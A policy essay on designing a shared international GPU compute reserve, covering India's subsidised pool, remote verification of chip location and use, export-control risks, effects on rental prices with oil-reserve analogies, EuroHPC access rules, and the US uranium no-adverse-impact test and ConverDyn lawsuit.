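India, a lower-middle-income country, began subsidizing access to compute without waiting for an international fund. Under its IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, private cloud companies bid to list GPUs on a government portal. Start-ups, universities and public bodies apply for them, and the government pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill.

By late 2025 the Indian government counted about 38,000 GPUs in the pool, at an average subsidised price of about 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour. The cheapest one-year H100 contracts worldwide cost $1.45 an hour at the time. The Indian average includes less powerful chips, so the discount on an H100 was smaller than the gap between these two prices.

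One start-up, Sarvam, received about 4,000 H100s, more than a tenth of the chips in the pool, for six months to build an Indian language model. That is around 17.5 million GPU-hours.

The pool shows that a government can assemble a lot of compute without owning it, but it is weaker evidence that users can count on getting that compute. Indian founders still described long waits in October 2026, although some of them may not have applied to the pool. Suppliers also made their first bids during a slump in rental prices. If the full 40% subsidy applied, a supplier received about 108 rupees, or $1.24, for the average hour, and by late 2026 it could probably have charged another customer more.

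### What a recipient would give up

For compute, the nearest equivalent to forgoing an enrichment plant is agreeing not to train very powerful models without outside supervision.

Most countries with little compute would lose almost nothing by agreeing. Belfield notes that several governments have settled on about 10²⁶ calculations as the threshold for giving a training run extra scrutiny. At the same rate per chip as before, such a run takes 69 million H100-hours and costs about $190 million. A 1,000-chip reserve would need nearly eight years to complete it.

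For the same reason, the supplier would get little in return, since it would be subsidising countries to refrain from something they couldn't do. Restraint would matter more from countries rich enough to buy chips by the thousand, but a subsidised reserve wouldn't induce them to agree. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent his agreement. He would have to influence them by withholding chips, as export controls do, which is different from how a fuel bank works.

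Belfield expects critics to call the agreement arrogant and unfair, as they have the Nonproliferation Treaty, because it divides countries into those that may have a dangerous ability and those that may not. He replies that export controls already divide them, and that the agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. That is a fair answer for countries already under controls, but a country that can buy chips freely today would only take on new obligations.

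Suppliers might also fear that sharing would speed up an arms race. Dennis and colleagues explain that a country has less reason to race for AI's benefits if it receives a share of them, but that help which narrows the technical gap can tempt a lagging country to compete. A few hundred chips for crop research would hardly have either effect. The concern is more serious for a reserve big enough to train leading models.

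A bargain about frontier training would be mostly symbolic for small users. Ordinary conditions would do more good: no resale of GPU-hours, no help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the same security checks that domestic applicants face.

### Checking use from a distance

If the chips stay in a data centre that the reserve controls, its managers can see how many chips each account is using and for how long, without visiting users. They can also limit how many chips a user may link together, which rules out a very large training run.

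Chips that a recipient keeps in its own country are harder to supervise. Belfield proposes starting with a registry that gives each advanced chip an identity number and records every transfer. He thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, would be enough to start one. Auditors could then visit randomly chosen sites to check that the chips are there.

They could also test a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply from a chip 200 kilometres away can arrive in just over two milliseconds, while one from 3,000 kilometres away takes at least 30. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip moved from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but it would be tens of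 milliseconds, so the move would be easier to detect than that figure suggests.

A similar method can reveal undeclared work. The auditor sends random chips a calculation, and a chip that fails to return the answer in time may be busy with something its owner hasn't reported. The auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing, which protects trade secrets but limits what the auditor can prove. For example, the test can't distinguish a speech model for Swahili from a model for breaking into computers, since both can use the same number of GPU-hours.

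Somebody has to look at the work itself to find out its purpose. MAGIC's managers would monitor what people used the compute bank for, but a health ministry might refuse to put patient records on machines that foreign officials could inspect. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that even the machine's operator can't read, would keep the records private, but they would also hide a dangerous project. One compromise would be to inspect the application and the finished model but not the data.

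The strongest control in Belfield's plan is a remote shut-off. A chip would slow down or stop without a regularly renewed digital certificate. This would make stolen chips nearly worthless, and a country with the chips on its own soil would still need somebody else's permission to use them.

### Three motives and what each requires

Whether remote access is good enough depends on why a country wants compute and why another offers it. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives for sharing the benefits of AI. The first is economic development, and the second is technological self-determination, meaning a nation's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical, where a leading AI state shares to win allies, markets or support for its rules.

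Remote access is often the best choice for development. A university that wants to train a model to recognise cassava disease needs chips for a few weeks and has no use for a data centre afterwards. Remote access also keeps local power cuts from interrupting the training. Velasco and colleagues agree that not every country needs its own computing infrastructure, and suggest that neighbouring countries share a regional centre, since a national one can be too expensive to build and then stand underused. If the main concern is poverty, though, giving people cash may help them more than providing compute.

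Remote access does much less for self-determination. Engineers gain valuable experience of training models, but they don't learn to run a data centre, and a foreign operator decides which software and chips they use. The conditions attached to access can even leave a country more dependent than before. Dennis and colleagues give the examples of a supplier that forbids recipients to develop competing models, or that requires them to use only its own cloud service.

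A donor with geopolitical motives may like remote access because the donor can withdraw it, which is also why a recipient dislikes it. Dennis and colleagues list the provider's ability to adjust or withdraw access as needed among the advantages of cloud computing. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of the longer report with the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis point out that a leading state may welcome the dependence that sharing creates. A reserve is meant to stop anyone from withdrawing access at will, so a donor who wants influence will resist the terms that would make the promise of access reliable.

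The motives can still overlap in some cases. China has pledged to support AI infrastructure in poorer countries, and in 2024 the United States announced a $100 million partnership for AI access and training in those countries. A country courted by both could ask each for firmer guarantees than it would offer without the competition, but a country that neither needs has much less bargaining power.

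### When the supplier's government changes its mind

A foreign user's guarantee of access to compute is most vulnerable to other countries' laws. The government of the country hosting a data centre can order it to stop serving a customer, and the governments that control chip exports can block replacement chips. Belfield counts only five places that matter in the supply of advanced chips (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), and all are in the American alliance system.

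Export policy can change before a research project ends. In January 2025 the American government published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries. A new administration withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply. Governments that had planned around the cap probably welcomed the withdrawal, but the episode shows how little time buyers may have to adjust.

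Companies also restrict access by country. Dennis and colleagues found that in January 2025 OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in seven United Nations member states, including Iran and Venezuela. Anthropic didn't offer its Claude models in those seven countries or in Libya and Myanmar. A researcher in Tripoli could therefore use ChatGPT but not Claude.

A cut-off would take effect at once. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits may be worse off after losing them than if it had never had them. A clinic that had replaced its records staff with a remote AI service, for example, could be in this position.

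### Remedies and their gaps

A trustee could spread the reserve over several host countries. To keep a promise of 1,000 chips after losing any one site, it would need two sites with 1,000 each, three with 500 each, or four with 334 each. In general, *n* equal sites need spare capacity of 1/(*n* − 1) of the promised amount. With three sites, the 500 spare H100s would cost about $12 million a year at $2.74 an hour, minus any income from running interruptible jobs. This calculation assumes that the sites fail separately. If all three host countries follow American policy, a single decision in Washington could close every site, so at least one site should be in a country with a different foreign policy, though that country may have more trouble getting the chips.

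Advance licences address a different risk, that a supplier's government cuts off access during a dispute. The government would approve exports to the reserve and service to its users in advance, and would list the only grounds on which it could withdraw approval. Britain's enrichment bond used this method for reactor fuel. A compute licence would have to cover more, because the reserve needs permission to operate every day and new chips every few years. It would have to include future chips as well as current models such as the H100, which will become obsolete.

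A neutral operator could decide who gets compute without consulting the supplier or the host. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site for MAGIC because it has technical skill, political stability and strong relations with both the United States and China. Neutral staff would make favouritism less likely, but they would still depend on the host for electricity and on the chipmaker for spare parts and software updates. If the chips could be shut off remotely, the operator would need a share of control over the shut-off to be neutral. Belfield lists multiparty control among the features that chip designers could add. A reserve might, for example, require two of three parties to agree before anyone could switch its chips off.

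| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Several host countries | One host closing its site | Hosts that act together; the cost of spare chips |
| Advance licences | A slow or political decision on each request | A government that breaks its promise; new generations of chips |
| Neutral operator | Favouritism in choosing users | Dependence on the host for power and on the maker for parts |
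| Chips in the recipient's country | A foreign operator closing an account | Export permission for replacements; local power and staff; any remote shut-off |

These remedies work best together. An operator with three sites could still run out of new chips if it had no licences, and one with licences but only a single site could lose all its compute to its host. Even the full set would be unlikely to protect a country that all the big suppliers had decided to isolate, but it could protect one that had quarrelled with a single supplier. The uranium banks can provide about the same level of protection.

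Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a country could train a model on the reserve and keep a copy at home, with enough chips to run it. This would limit the damage if the country later lost access to the reserve. It couldn't train the next version, but its clinics, for example, could keep using the current one.

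## How a reserve moves the compute market, and the rules that limit it

Every chip in a reserve is one that another customer could have rented. A reserve therefore affects people who never apply to it, including some of the small buyers it is meant to help. It can affect them in four ways.

If the trustee rents 1,000 H100s in a month when suppliers have few to spare, other customers bid against each other for the rest and rental prices rise.

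Providers lose customers when the trustee gives computing time away or sells it cheaply. A start-up about to pay a neocloud $54,800 for 20,000 GPU-hours, at the mid-October price of $2.74, will cancel if the reserve offers the same hours for free. This hurts providers most in a slump, when the chips may stand idle. In a shortage, the neocloud loses little because it rents the chips to the next customer, but that is also when the reserve's own purchases hurt other customers most.

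A reserve can also crowd out other spare capacity before it releases any compute, because people plan around it. A university that counts on the reserve has less reason to pay for spare capacity of its own, and a cloud company has less reason to keep chips free for the next shortage if a public body will undercut it then.

Finally, cheap hours may act as a cash subsidy and produce no extra research. A user can sublet them at the market price. Or the start-up can use them for work it had already budgeted for and spend the $54,800 on salaries.

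### Estimating the effect on rents

Basic supply and demand gives a rough estimate of how much the reserve's purchases raise rents. It depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to price. A supply elasticity of 0.1 means that a 10% rise in rents brings 1% more compute onto the market. A demand elasticity of 0.5 means that the same rise makes customers rent 5% less. The estimate is

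proportional price change ≈ (1 − *d*)*q* ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

Here *q* is the reserve's purchases as a share of the market, and *d* is the share of its hours that go to users who would have bought compute anyway. Those users leave the private market when the reserve serves them, so the extra demand is (1 − *d*)*q*. Rents rise until new supply and cutbacks by other customers together equal that amount, so the formula adds the two elasticities.

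The table shows a reserve that buys 1% of the market. The elasticities are illustrative, since nobody appears to have published measured ones for GPU rentals.

| | Supply nearly fixed | Supply flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Supply elasticity | 0.1 | 2 |
| Demand elasticity | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rise in rents if no user would have bought anyway | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Rise in rents if 40% of the hours replace purchases | 1.0% | 0.2% |
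| Share of the reserve's hours that other customers give up, if no user would have bought anyway | 83% | 33% |

The supply of compute is nearly fixed over a few months. When customers have booked new capacity well ahead, as they had in early 2026, higher rents bring hardly any more chips, so a reserve's purchase raises rents until another customer drops out. Given a year or two, suppliers can order more chips and build more data centres, and the same purchase raises rents much less.

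The last row of the table matters at least as much as the prices. When supply is nearly fixed, five-sixths of the reserve's hours come from other customers who cut back, likely those with the least money. So in a shortage, a reserve mostly changes who gets compute. That may be what its founders want, but it is an improvement only if the trustee allocates compute better than the market does.

If a reserve's users would all have bought the same hours anyway, the reserve has no effect on rents. But it also gives nobody extra compute, so a trustee shouldn't aim to have no effect on rents.

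A realistic reserve would have a tiny effect on the whole market. The 1,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples is only 2% to 4% of what an AI lab takes in a single order. In a market of a million comparable chips, it would raise rents by about 0.17% even with supply nearly fixed, or half a cent on an hourly rent of $2.74. But if the trustee rented all 1,000 from a pool of 20,000 H100s available on short terms, it would be taking 5% of that pool, and rents there could rise by around 8%, or 23 cents an hour. Other small teams would pay the extra. A trustee would do less harm if it signed long contracts, as AI labs do, instead of renting on the short-term market.

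The formula also assumes that rents move freely. When suppliers hold their prices steady, as on-demand suppliers did in early 2026, a purchase by the reserve lengthens the queue instead of raising rents, and anyone who looks only at prices will miss the harm.

### What oil releases did to prices

In 2022 the US Treasury used essentially this method on oil. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the US government decided to sell 180 million barrels from its reserve over six months, and its partners in the IEA another 60 million. Together that was about 1.33 million barrels a day, or 1.3% of world consumption. Harris and Wolfram (2022), in *The Price Impact of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release*, assumed that oil producers wouldn't respond and that the demand elasticity was between 0.08 and 0.20. The formula then gives a fall in the oil price of 7% to 17%. They estimated that this would save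 American drivers 17 to 42 cents a gallon if refiners passed on the full reduction. Another method, which treats the release as a change in total stocks, gave 38 cents.

The top of that range is two and a half times the bottom, entirely because of the choice of elasticity. Harris and Wolfram also worked for the administration that had ordered the release. An expert quoted in E&E News' *Biden's use of oil reserves overshadows past presidents* called their estimates reasonable but thought they rested on some "fairly heroic assumptions". A similar estimate for compute would be even less reliable, because economists have studied oil demand for decades, much longer than they have studied demand for compute.

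Measuring the effect afterwards is hard because governments sell oil when prices are high, so a simple comparison would make the sales look like the cause of high prices. In *Does Drawing Down the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Help Stabilize Oil Prices?*, Kilian and Zhou (2020) built a statistical model of the world oil market from monthly data for 1977 to 2018. They separated changes in the American reserve that were a response to the market from those that were not. The second group made up about 55% of the variation, and they used it to estimate what the price would have been without each intervention.

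| Change in the American reserve | Estimated effect on the price of a barrel | Measured after |
|---|---|---|
| Releases after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990 | −$2 | 7 months |
| Release after Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | −$3 | 3 months |
| Release during the Libyan crisis, 2011 | −$12 | 4 months |
| Filling the reserve, 2001 to 2005 | +$4 | 43 months |

Kilian and Zhou call the effects modest. In one version of their model, they can't rule out that a typical release leaves the price unchanged. The estimates could also be too low, because traders who expect a release may push the price down before it happens, and the model can attribute that fall to other causes. Another study, *Can U.S. strategic petroleum reserves calm a tight market*, finds that American releases affected neither OPEC's production nor the price of imported inputs.

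The oil release of March 2026 shows how easily raw prices can mislead people. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose 3.4% on the morning of the announcement, Quartz reported. Five days later it was above $102, about $10 higher than at the announcement. *IEA could release more oil stocks if needed, agency chief says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Fatih Birol, the IEA's head, nevertheless said the decision had calmed the market, since oil was cheaper than a week earlier. The price had peaked at $119.50 that week earlier. Both comparisons are accurate, but neither measures the effect of the release, because news from the war was moving the price the whole time.

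In a model from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, a one-quarter wartime closure of the Strait of Hormuz raises the price of American crude from $60 to $98 a barrel, and the price then falls to $68 the following quarter. A reserve's effect of a few dollars would be hard to detect amid a swing that large.

The figure for filling the American oil stock is the most relevant to a compute reserve, because the trustee has to buy chips before it can help anyone. The American government bought oil steadily for years and seems to have raised the price only a little. But oil trades on a deep world market, and a trustee renting scarce chips from a handful of suppliers could raise prices more.

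### When public stocks replace private ones

Wright and Williams (1982) pointed out in *The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions* that a government that stores oil has to consider how private companies will react. A company stores oil hoping to sell it at a high price in a crisis. If the government promises to sell its own stock in a crisis, that profit shrinks and the company stores less. In the extreme case, where public and private storage cost the same and nothing distorts the market, each extra public barrel replaces a private one and the country is no safer.

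Wright and Williams conclude that public storage is justified only if something distorts the private market. In their example, companies that expect the government to cap prices in a crisis store too little, and a public stock can repair much of the damage.

There is good evidence that some displacement happens. *Testing substitution between private and public storage in the U.S. oil market* (Scheitrum, Carter and Jaffe, 2017) found significant substitution between public and private crude stocks, and changes in private stocks around presidential announcements about the reserve. Jaffe later gave an example in *Harvey Lessons for U.S. Export Role*. After pipelines were reversed to carry American crude south to the Gulf coast, refineries in the middle of the country had less access to the public reserve and began to hold more oil themselves.

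Private companies don't reliably build a reserve just because the government hasn't. California's refineries also have poor access to the public reserve, but Jaffe reports that they haven't stored enough to cover occasional accidents, and that drivers have paid billions of dollars in higher prices as a result.

Computing time, unlike oil, can't be stored. A refinery can buy oil from the public reserve and store it, and *Oil inventory behavior*, a study of American oil stocks, warns that a release achieves nothing if private companies store all of it. A public compute reserve would instead displace private capacity by leading users to contract for less of their own. Suppose ten universities would each have rented 40 spare chips, but each cuts that to 20 when a public reserve of 400 opens. The country has gained 200 chips of spare capacity for the price of 400.

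Wright and Williams's condition is also a useful test for a compute reserve. The best candidate for a distortion is probably the lending system, which leads neoclouds to prefer large customers and can shut out a small team that would pay the going rate. Another is the fear that a government would commandeer chips in an emergency, which makes companies expect less profit from keeping spare chips. The public value of safety research is a weaker candidate, because it doesn't show that private companies hold too little spare capacity.

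### Six limiting rules

The American uranium reserve has three limits: it is modest in size, sells only as a last resort, and charges a market-based price. According to the 2011 Federal Register notice, it is "designed to not disrupt or replace market mechanisms". A compute trustee could choose from six rules.

| Rule | What it curbs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Last resort | Loss of customers for providers; free hours for work the user would have paid for | Delay, paperwork and disputes over what counts as trying |
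| Market-based price | The same, plus resale and the weakening of private reserves | Excludes users without money |
| Size cap | The rise in rents; the weakening of private reserves | More refusals and no room for large projects |
| Ban on resale | Subletting for profit | Monitoring, and wasted hours if users can't return them |
| Purchases spread over time | The rise in rents | A slower start and exposure to later price rises |
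| Separate tariff for commercial users | Loss of customers for providers; subsidies to firms that can pay | Disputes over who is commercial |

A last-resort rule needs a test that staff can apply quickly. The trustee might require proof that three suppliers had failed to offer the chips within 14 days at no more than 20% above a published index. Even a good test doesn't reverse the effect of the reserve's own purchases, because the trustee took those chips off the market before anyone applied. A reserve of a given size affects rents most when it is idle, because nobody has left the private market to use it and *d* is zero. The trustee can return most of that capacity to other users by letting them run interruptible jobs on the idle chips.

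To charge the market price, the trustee must decide what that price is. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised price for an H100 was 29% above the index of completed rentals. The American oil reserve avoids guessing by holding auctions. Companies bid a premium or discount to the market price, and the amount they pay depends on the market price around delivery. O'Keefe (2025), in *Price Adjustment and Competition in US Strategic Petroleum Reserve Drawdowns*, estimates that this design saved the government tens of millions of dollars in the 2022 sale. In a compute auction, a small firm that bid ten cents below the index in March for chips in May would pay $2.90 if the index had reached $3 by May. But auctions favour whoever has the most money, so they would suit only the hours that a trustee means to sell to firms.

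The effect of selling from a reserve can also depend on when the goods are delivered. The model in *Competition in the US petroleum refining industry* predicts that selling reserve oil for immediate delivery in a crisis increases the supply of fuel, but selling it for later delivery may raise current prices.

The trustee can also use the rent formula to set the size cap. To keep the rise in rents to 0.5% or less, it can buy up to 0.3% of the market if supply is nearly fixed, or up to 1.5% if supply is flexible. In a market of a million chips, those caps are 3,000 and 15,000. Until someone measures the elasticities, the lower cap is safer.

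A ban on resale has to cover more than subletting, because a start-up that uses free chips to run a chatbot for paying customers is also selling the reserve's computing time. Users also need a way to give hours back, because a team that can't sell or return its spare hours will probably waste them.

Spreading purchases out limits the rise in rents only if suppliers add capacity between purchases. Suppose the trustee buys 1% of the market in four quarterly steps. With supply nearly fixed, each step raises rents by about 0.4%. If new chips arrive between purchases, most of each rise can fade before the next. If none arrive, the four rises add up to the same 1.7% as a single purchase, because the reserve keeps everything it buys.

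Slow buying can also be expensive. A trustee that spread its purchases of one-year H100 contracts over the year to October 2026 would have paid 60% more for the last batch than for the first. It could protect itself by agreeing the price in advance. S&P Global (2022) reported that the US Department of Energy had proposed such fixed-price forward purchases to refill the oil reserve.

The oil reserve can also allow deferrals and exchanges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve*. In a deferral, a company that owes the reserve oil delivers it later. In an exchange, a company borrows oil and repays it with a little extra. A compute supplier could similarly keep its chips on the market during a shortage and owe the compute reserve more hours afterwards. But the compute reserve's users need chips most during a shortage. Kilian and Zhou also find that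 exchanges eventually raise the oil price.

A small reserve doesn't need to apply every rule in full. If a 1,000-chip cluster raises rents by half a cent, making every applicant spend two weeks collecting refusals would probably do more harm than it prevented. The ban on resale and the separate commercial tariff are worth having in a reserve of any size, because they protect the reserve's purpose as well as the market.

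### How EuroHPC treats companies

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries share supercomputers, already has rules for commercial users. Nagar and Eaves write that researchers can use it free of charge. Companies can also take part if they commit to publishing the results.

The duty to publish helps protect providers from losing sales. A company with a valuable secret method will usually prefer to rent chips privately, so the customers most willing to pay tend to exclude themselves. That should reduce the number of free hours that replace purchases. The burden falls on small firms whose only asset is the method they would have to publish.

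In January 2026 the EU amended EuroHPC's founding regulation to allow "AI gigafactories", very large data centres that public and private partners would build together. The European policy group Open Future writes in *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) that the amendment gives the EU a legal basis for owning a share of the gigafactories' computing time and redistributing it to European start-ups.

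Under the recitals (the part explaining the law's purpose) of the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), member states should also voluntarily give EuroHPC a "reasonable share" of time on their gigafactories and on their AI factories, which are smaller public AI supercomputing centres. EuroHPC should use this time primarily to give start-ups and other small and medium-sized firms access for research or innovation.

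A firm with 20 employees might train an experimental translation model. This is research or innovation, so the firm is the kind of user the recital describes. Six months later, it might want to run the finished model for paying customers. That is ordinary business, and the firm should rent its chips from a provider. Between these two stages, it might adapt the model for one large customer. The firm would call this innovation, but a rival cloud provider would call it a subsidised sale, and the recital's wording doesn't make clear which it is.

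The price a company pays can depend on its size as well as on what it does. The European Commission's proposal of July 2025 offered free access to public-law bodies and certain small and medium-sized firms, according to a summary by BILL, a site that tracks legislation (*European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)*), which implies that larger companies would pay. Before adopting the amendment, the Council of the EU clarified the conditions for start-ups and small firms and how long their access would last. Size is easier to check than purpose, but it is a poor guide to need, since a start-up with 50 employees and €100 million from investors can still count as a small firm.

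The private partners in a gigafactory also have an interest in who gets free hours. Under the proposal, BILL reports, the EU could pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment. If hours were divided in proportion to funding, the EU would get at most 17% of them, and the other partners could use or sell the rest. Those partners lose a customer whenever a start-up that could have paid takes free hours, so they have reason to press for narrow eligibility.

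Under the recital on member states, countries contribute only if they choose to, and only computing time that is available and not already committed. This takes few chips away from other customers, but a start-up can't rely on it because there might be very little time available in a shortage.

### Researchers who cannot pay the market price

The rules that protect the market best also help poor applicants least. Suppose the university team that studies how AI models behave during tests has only $10,000 for compute. Under terms like those of the uranium bank, it would have to prove that no supplier would serve it and then pay $88,000 for its GPU-hours. These terms would keep the reserve from taking business from providers or subsidizing anyone, but the team could not afford to do the study.

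Giving everyone free compute hours solves the team's problem but brings back most of the market effects. Under two other arrangements, firms that can afford the market price still pay it.

| Terms | What the team pays | What a firm pays for the same hours | Who covers the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last resort at market price | $88,000, so it drops out | $88,000 | Nobody |
| Free for everyone | Nothing | Nothing | The reserve |
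| Market price with a separate research grant | $10,000 | $88,000 | A research funder pays $78,000 |
| Two-tier tariff, with research at 10% of the market price | $8,800 | $88,000 | The reserve forgoes $79,500 |

If subsidies come as separate grants, the reserve sells guaranteed access to everyone at the same price, and a research funder decides whose work to subsidize. Each body does what it knows how to do, and the cost of the subsidy appears in a budget. The funder could also send a team to a commercial provider during a market slump, when guaranteed access is worth little. The ban on resale is still necessary, because a team could otherwise sublet its grant-funded hours and keep the money.

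The weakness of a grant is that it may come too late. If the funder meets twice a year and the reserve can hold chips for only a month, a team may win the money after its hold on the chips has expired. The trustee could avoid this by running its own grant fund and using one application to decide on both the chips and the money. It would then need to keep the fund's accounts separate, or the subsidy would be indistinguishable from other spending in the general budget.

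A two-tier tariff requires only one decision, which suits countries whose research funders are slow or short of money. But the firms' payments won't cover the discount. In the 1,000-chip example, if the chips were always busy, the 200 for small firms would earn $4.8 million a year at $2.74 per chip-hour. The 700 for safety researchers, universities and nonprofits would earn $1.7 million at a tenth of that price, compared with $16.8 million at the full price. The discount would therefore reduce the reserve's income by $15.1 million a year, about three times what the firms pay, so the reserve would still need public money.

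The gap between the research and market tariffs also gives firms a reason to pose as researchers. On a project of 100,000 GPU-hours, the research tariff saves $247,000, which is enough to justify recruiting a professor to sign the application. Regardless of who applies, the trustee could charge the research tariff to teams that publish their results and the market tariff to teams that keep them private. If a research project became a product before anyone published, the team would owe the difference.

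Neither arrangement avoids the effect on rents. The university team could not have bought its hours, so *d* is zero, and other customers must give up some compute unless suppliers add more. A grant or a research tariff makes the subsidy visible and limits it to people who need it, but in a shortage other customers still wait longer or pay more.

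## Whether a reserve's market effects must be assessed and published

Customers who will wait longer or pay more because of a reserve have an interest in knowing its effects beforehand, as do the companies that rent out chips. Officials may have a duty to estimate these effects before they act without having a duty to publish the estimate. For example, before most commercial sales of American government uranium, the Secretary of Energy must find that the sale won't seriously harm domestic producers, but the law that requires this finding doesn't mention publishing it.

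### The test for government uranium

The American government owns a lot of surplus uranium, and selling too much at once could hurt private producers. Section 3112(d) of the USEC Privatization Act of 1996, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Uranium transfers and sales*, sets three conditions for selling natural or low-enriched uranium from the Department of Energy's stockpile. The President must determine that national security doesn't require the material. The price must be at least fair market value. The Secretary of Energy must determine that the sale will have no "adverse material impact" on the domestic uranium mining, conversion or enrichment industry. Conversion turns mined uranium concentrate into the compound that enrichment plants use.

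Some transfers of enriched uranium are exempt. The Secretary may supply anyone for national security purposes, and may supply federal agencies with material that doesn't meet commercial specifications. Transfers to nonprofits, educational institutions, and state and local agencies are also exempt, unless the recipient would use the uranium to generate electricity commercially.

A compute law that copied the exemption for nonprofits and educational institutions would excuse the trustee from assessing most of what it did. The exemption does little harm with uranium. The Department of Energy's *Excess Uranium Management* (2015) explains that research reactors needed a higher enrichment than any commercial supplier could then provide, so government deliveries took no business from anyone. But universities rent GPUs from companies, and free hours would replace some of those rentals.

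The uranium test also covers only sales and protects only producers. A compute law would need to cover purchases too, because they raise rental prices for other customers.

Congress has added a narrow disclosure rule. Under the U.S. Code (2021), the Secretary must notify the Appropriations Committees of both houses at least 30 days before providing any uranium. The notice gives the amount, the recipient, the date, the estimated market value and what the department expects in return, which helps Congress check whether the government is getting a fair price. The notice doesn't have to include the effect on producers, and it goes to the committees rather than the public. The same provision limits each finding of no adverse impact to two calendar years.

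### How the department assessed its transfers in 2015

By 2015 the department was paying contractors partly in uranium to clean up an old enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, and to dilute highly enriched uranium. On 1 May 2015, Secretary Ernest Moniz approved transfers equivalent to up to 2,500 tonnes of natural uranium that year and 2,100 tonnes a year afterwards. The previous limit was 2,705 tonnes.

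The department had asked the public for information on 8 December 2014 and hired a consultancy, Energy Resources International, to estimate the effects. In March it released the consultancy's report, the comments and a list of factors it meant to consider, and invited a second round of comments. Uranium companies, power utilities, trade associations and local governments commented over the two rounds. The department published the comments without the parts that companies had marked confidential.

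The assessment covered six factors for each industry: prices, production at existing plants, employment, investment plans, long-term viability, and sales under two agreements on Russian uranium. It then compared how each industry would fare with and without the transfers. An industry's existing weakness therefore neither ruled out a transfer nor justified one.

| Industry | Forecast effect on price | Why the department expected limited harm |
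|---|---|---|
| Mining | $2.70 less per pound of concentrate, on average over ten years | Most producers sell mainly on long-term contracts |
| Conversion | $0.70 less per kilogram for prompt delivery; long-term contract prices stable | The only American converter sells almost entirely on long-term contracts |
| Enrichment | $5.25 less per unit of enrichment work in the near term, $5.40 later | The only American enricher has contracts that typically last ten years or more |

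The department concluded that the transfers might delay new mines and plants but wouldn't prevent them. To count as material, a harm had to be "of real import and great consequence" and greater than the harm from normal market fluctuations. This standard is lenient in a volatile market. One-year H100 rents rose 60% in the year to October 2026, so a reserve could raise rents by 10% and its operator could still claim that the effect was within the normal range. A fixed limit, such as the 0.5% rise in the earlier size-cap example, would be harder to interpret loosely.

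The department also had a conflict of interest, because it was judging transfers that paid its own expenses. A compute trustee that assessed its own purchases would have a similar conflict, so an outside body should probably make the finding as well as the estimates.

The department set its own limit in 2008, when it announced that putting uranium on the market generally shouldn't cause material harm if the amount was no more than 10% of American reactors' yearly needs. It dropped the guideline in 2013, and in 2014 its consultant estimated planned transfers at about 15% of those needs. A compute reserve could likewise drop its size cap unless the trust deed or a statute fixes it.

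### Later determinations

In 2017 Secretary Rick Perry cut the Portsmouth transfers from 1,600 to 1,200 tonnes a year. The legal test didn't require the cut, because the Department of Energy's *Excess Uranium Management* (2017) had found that neither rate would cause material harm. It forecast that the higher rate would lower the price of uranium concentrate by about $1.40 a pound over the next decade, and by $1.60 in the first few years, which was 6% or 7% of the market price. To explain the cut, Perry cited the public comments and the department's interest in healthy domestic industries, so an assessment can influence a decision even when it finds nothing unlawful.

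The 2017 analysis also included transfers exempt from the test, because exempt uranium affects prices too. A compute trustee should likewise include the hours it gives to universities when it estimates the reserve's total effect.

A smaller case shows that the apparent size of a reserve's effect depends heavily on which market is assessed. In November 2023 the Secretary approved up to 750 kilograms a year of uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, for producers of a medical isotope. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Secretarial Determination of No Adverse Material Impact on the Domestic Uranium Mining* (2023) calculates that making this much would take only about 0.2% of the uranium, conversion and enrichment that American reactors need each year. But the American company Centrus had just begun enriching uranium to this level on a trial basis, and the government's 750 kilograms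 would equal 83% of the 900 kilograms a year its contract called for.

The agency replied that demand would be large enough for both, citing an estimate of up to 40 tonnes by 2029 or 2030. That is plausible, but the estimate was for years after the two-year approval ended in November 2025. An assessor could similarly make a compute reserve look harmless by comparing its 1,000 chips with all the GPUs in the world instead of the few available on short contracts.

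### ConverDyn's lawsuit

ConverDyn sells the output of the only uranium conversion plant in the United States, in Metropolis, Illinois. In May 2014 the department approved the transfers of 2,705 tonnes a year. The department's own consultant had estimated that government uranium would reduce ConverDyn's sales by 7% to 8%. Because most of the plant's costs are fixed, the lost sales would also raise its production costs by 6% to 8%. ConverDyn sued four weeks after the approval and asked for an order to stop the transfers.

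In *ConverDyn v. Moniz* (2014), Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to halt the Energy Department's uranium sales while the case proceeded, because a loss of $10 million a year would not threaten the existence of a company with annual revenues of $100 million. But he thought ConverDyn would probably succeed in showing that the department's finding was arbitrary, and he called its analysis "the answer to the wrong question". Officials had asked whether government sales alone were responsible for the industry's condition, and had concluded that they were not the main cause. Congress had told them to find out whether the sales would do material harm, which is possible even in an industry with bigger problems.

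Later that year the department invited public comment on these determinations for the first time, according to ExchangeMonitor (2015), a trade publication. The 2015 analysis then compared the industry with and without the transfers. The timing suggests the lawsuit prompted both changes, though the department may have had other reasons.

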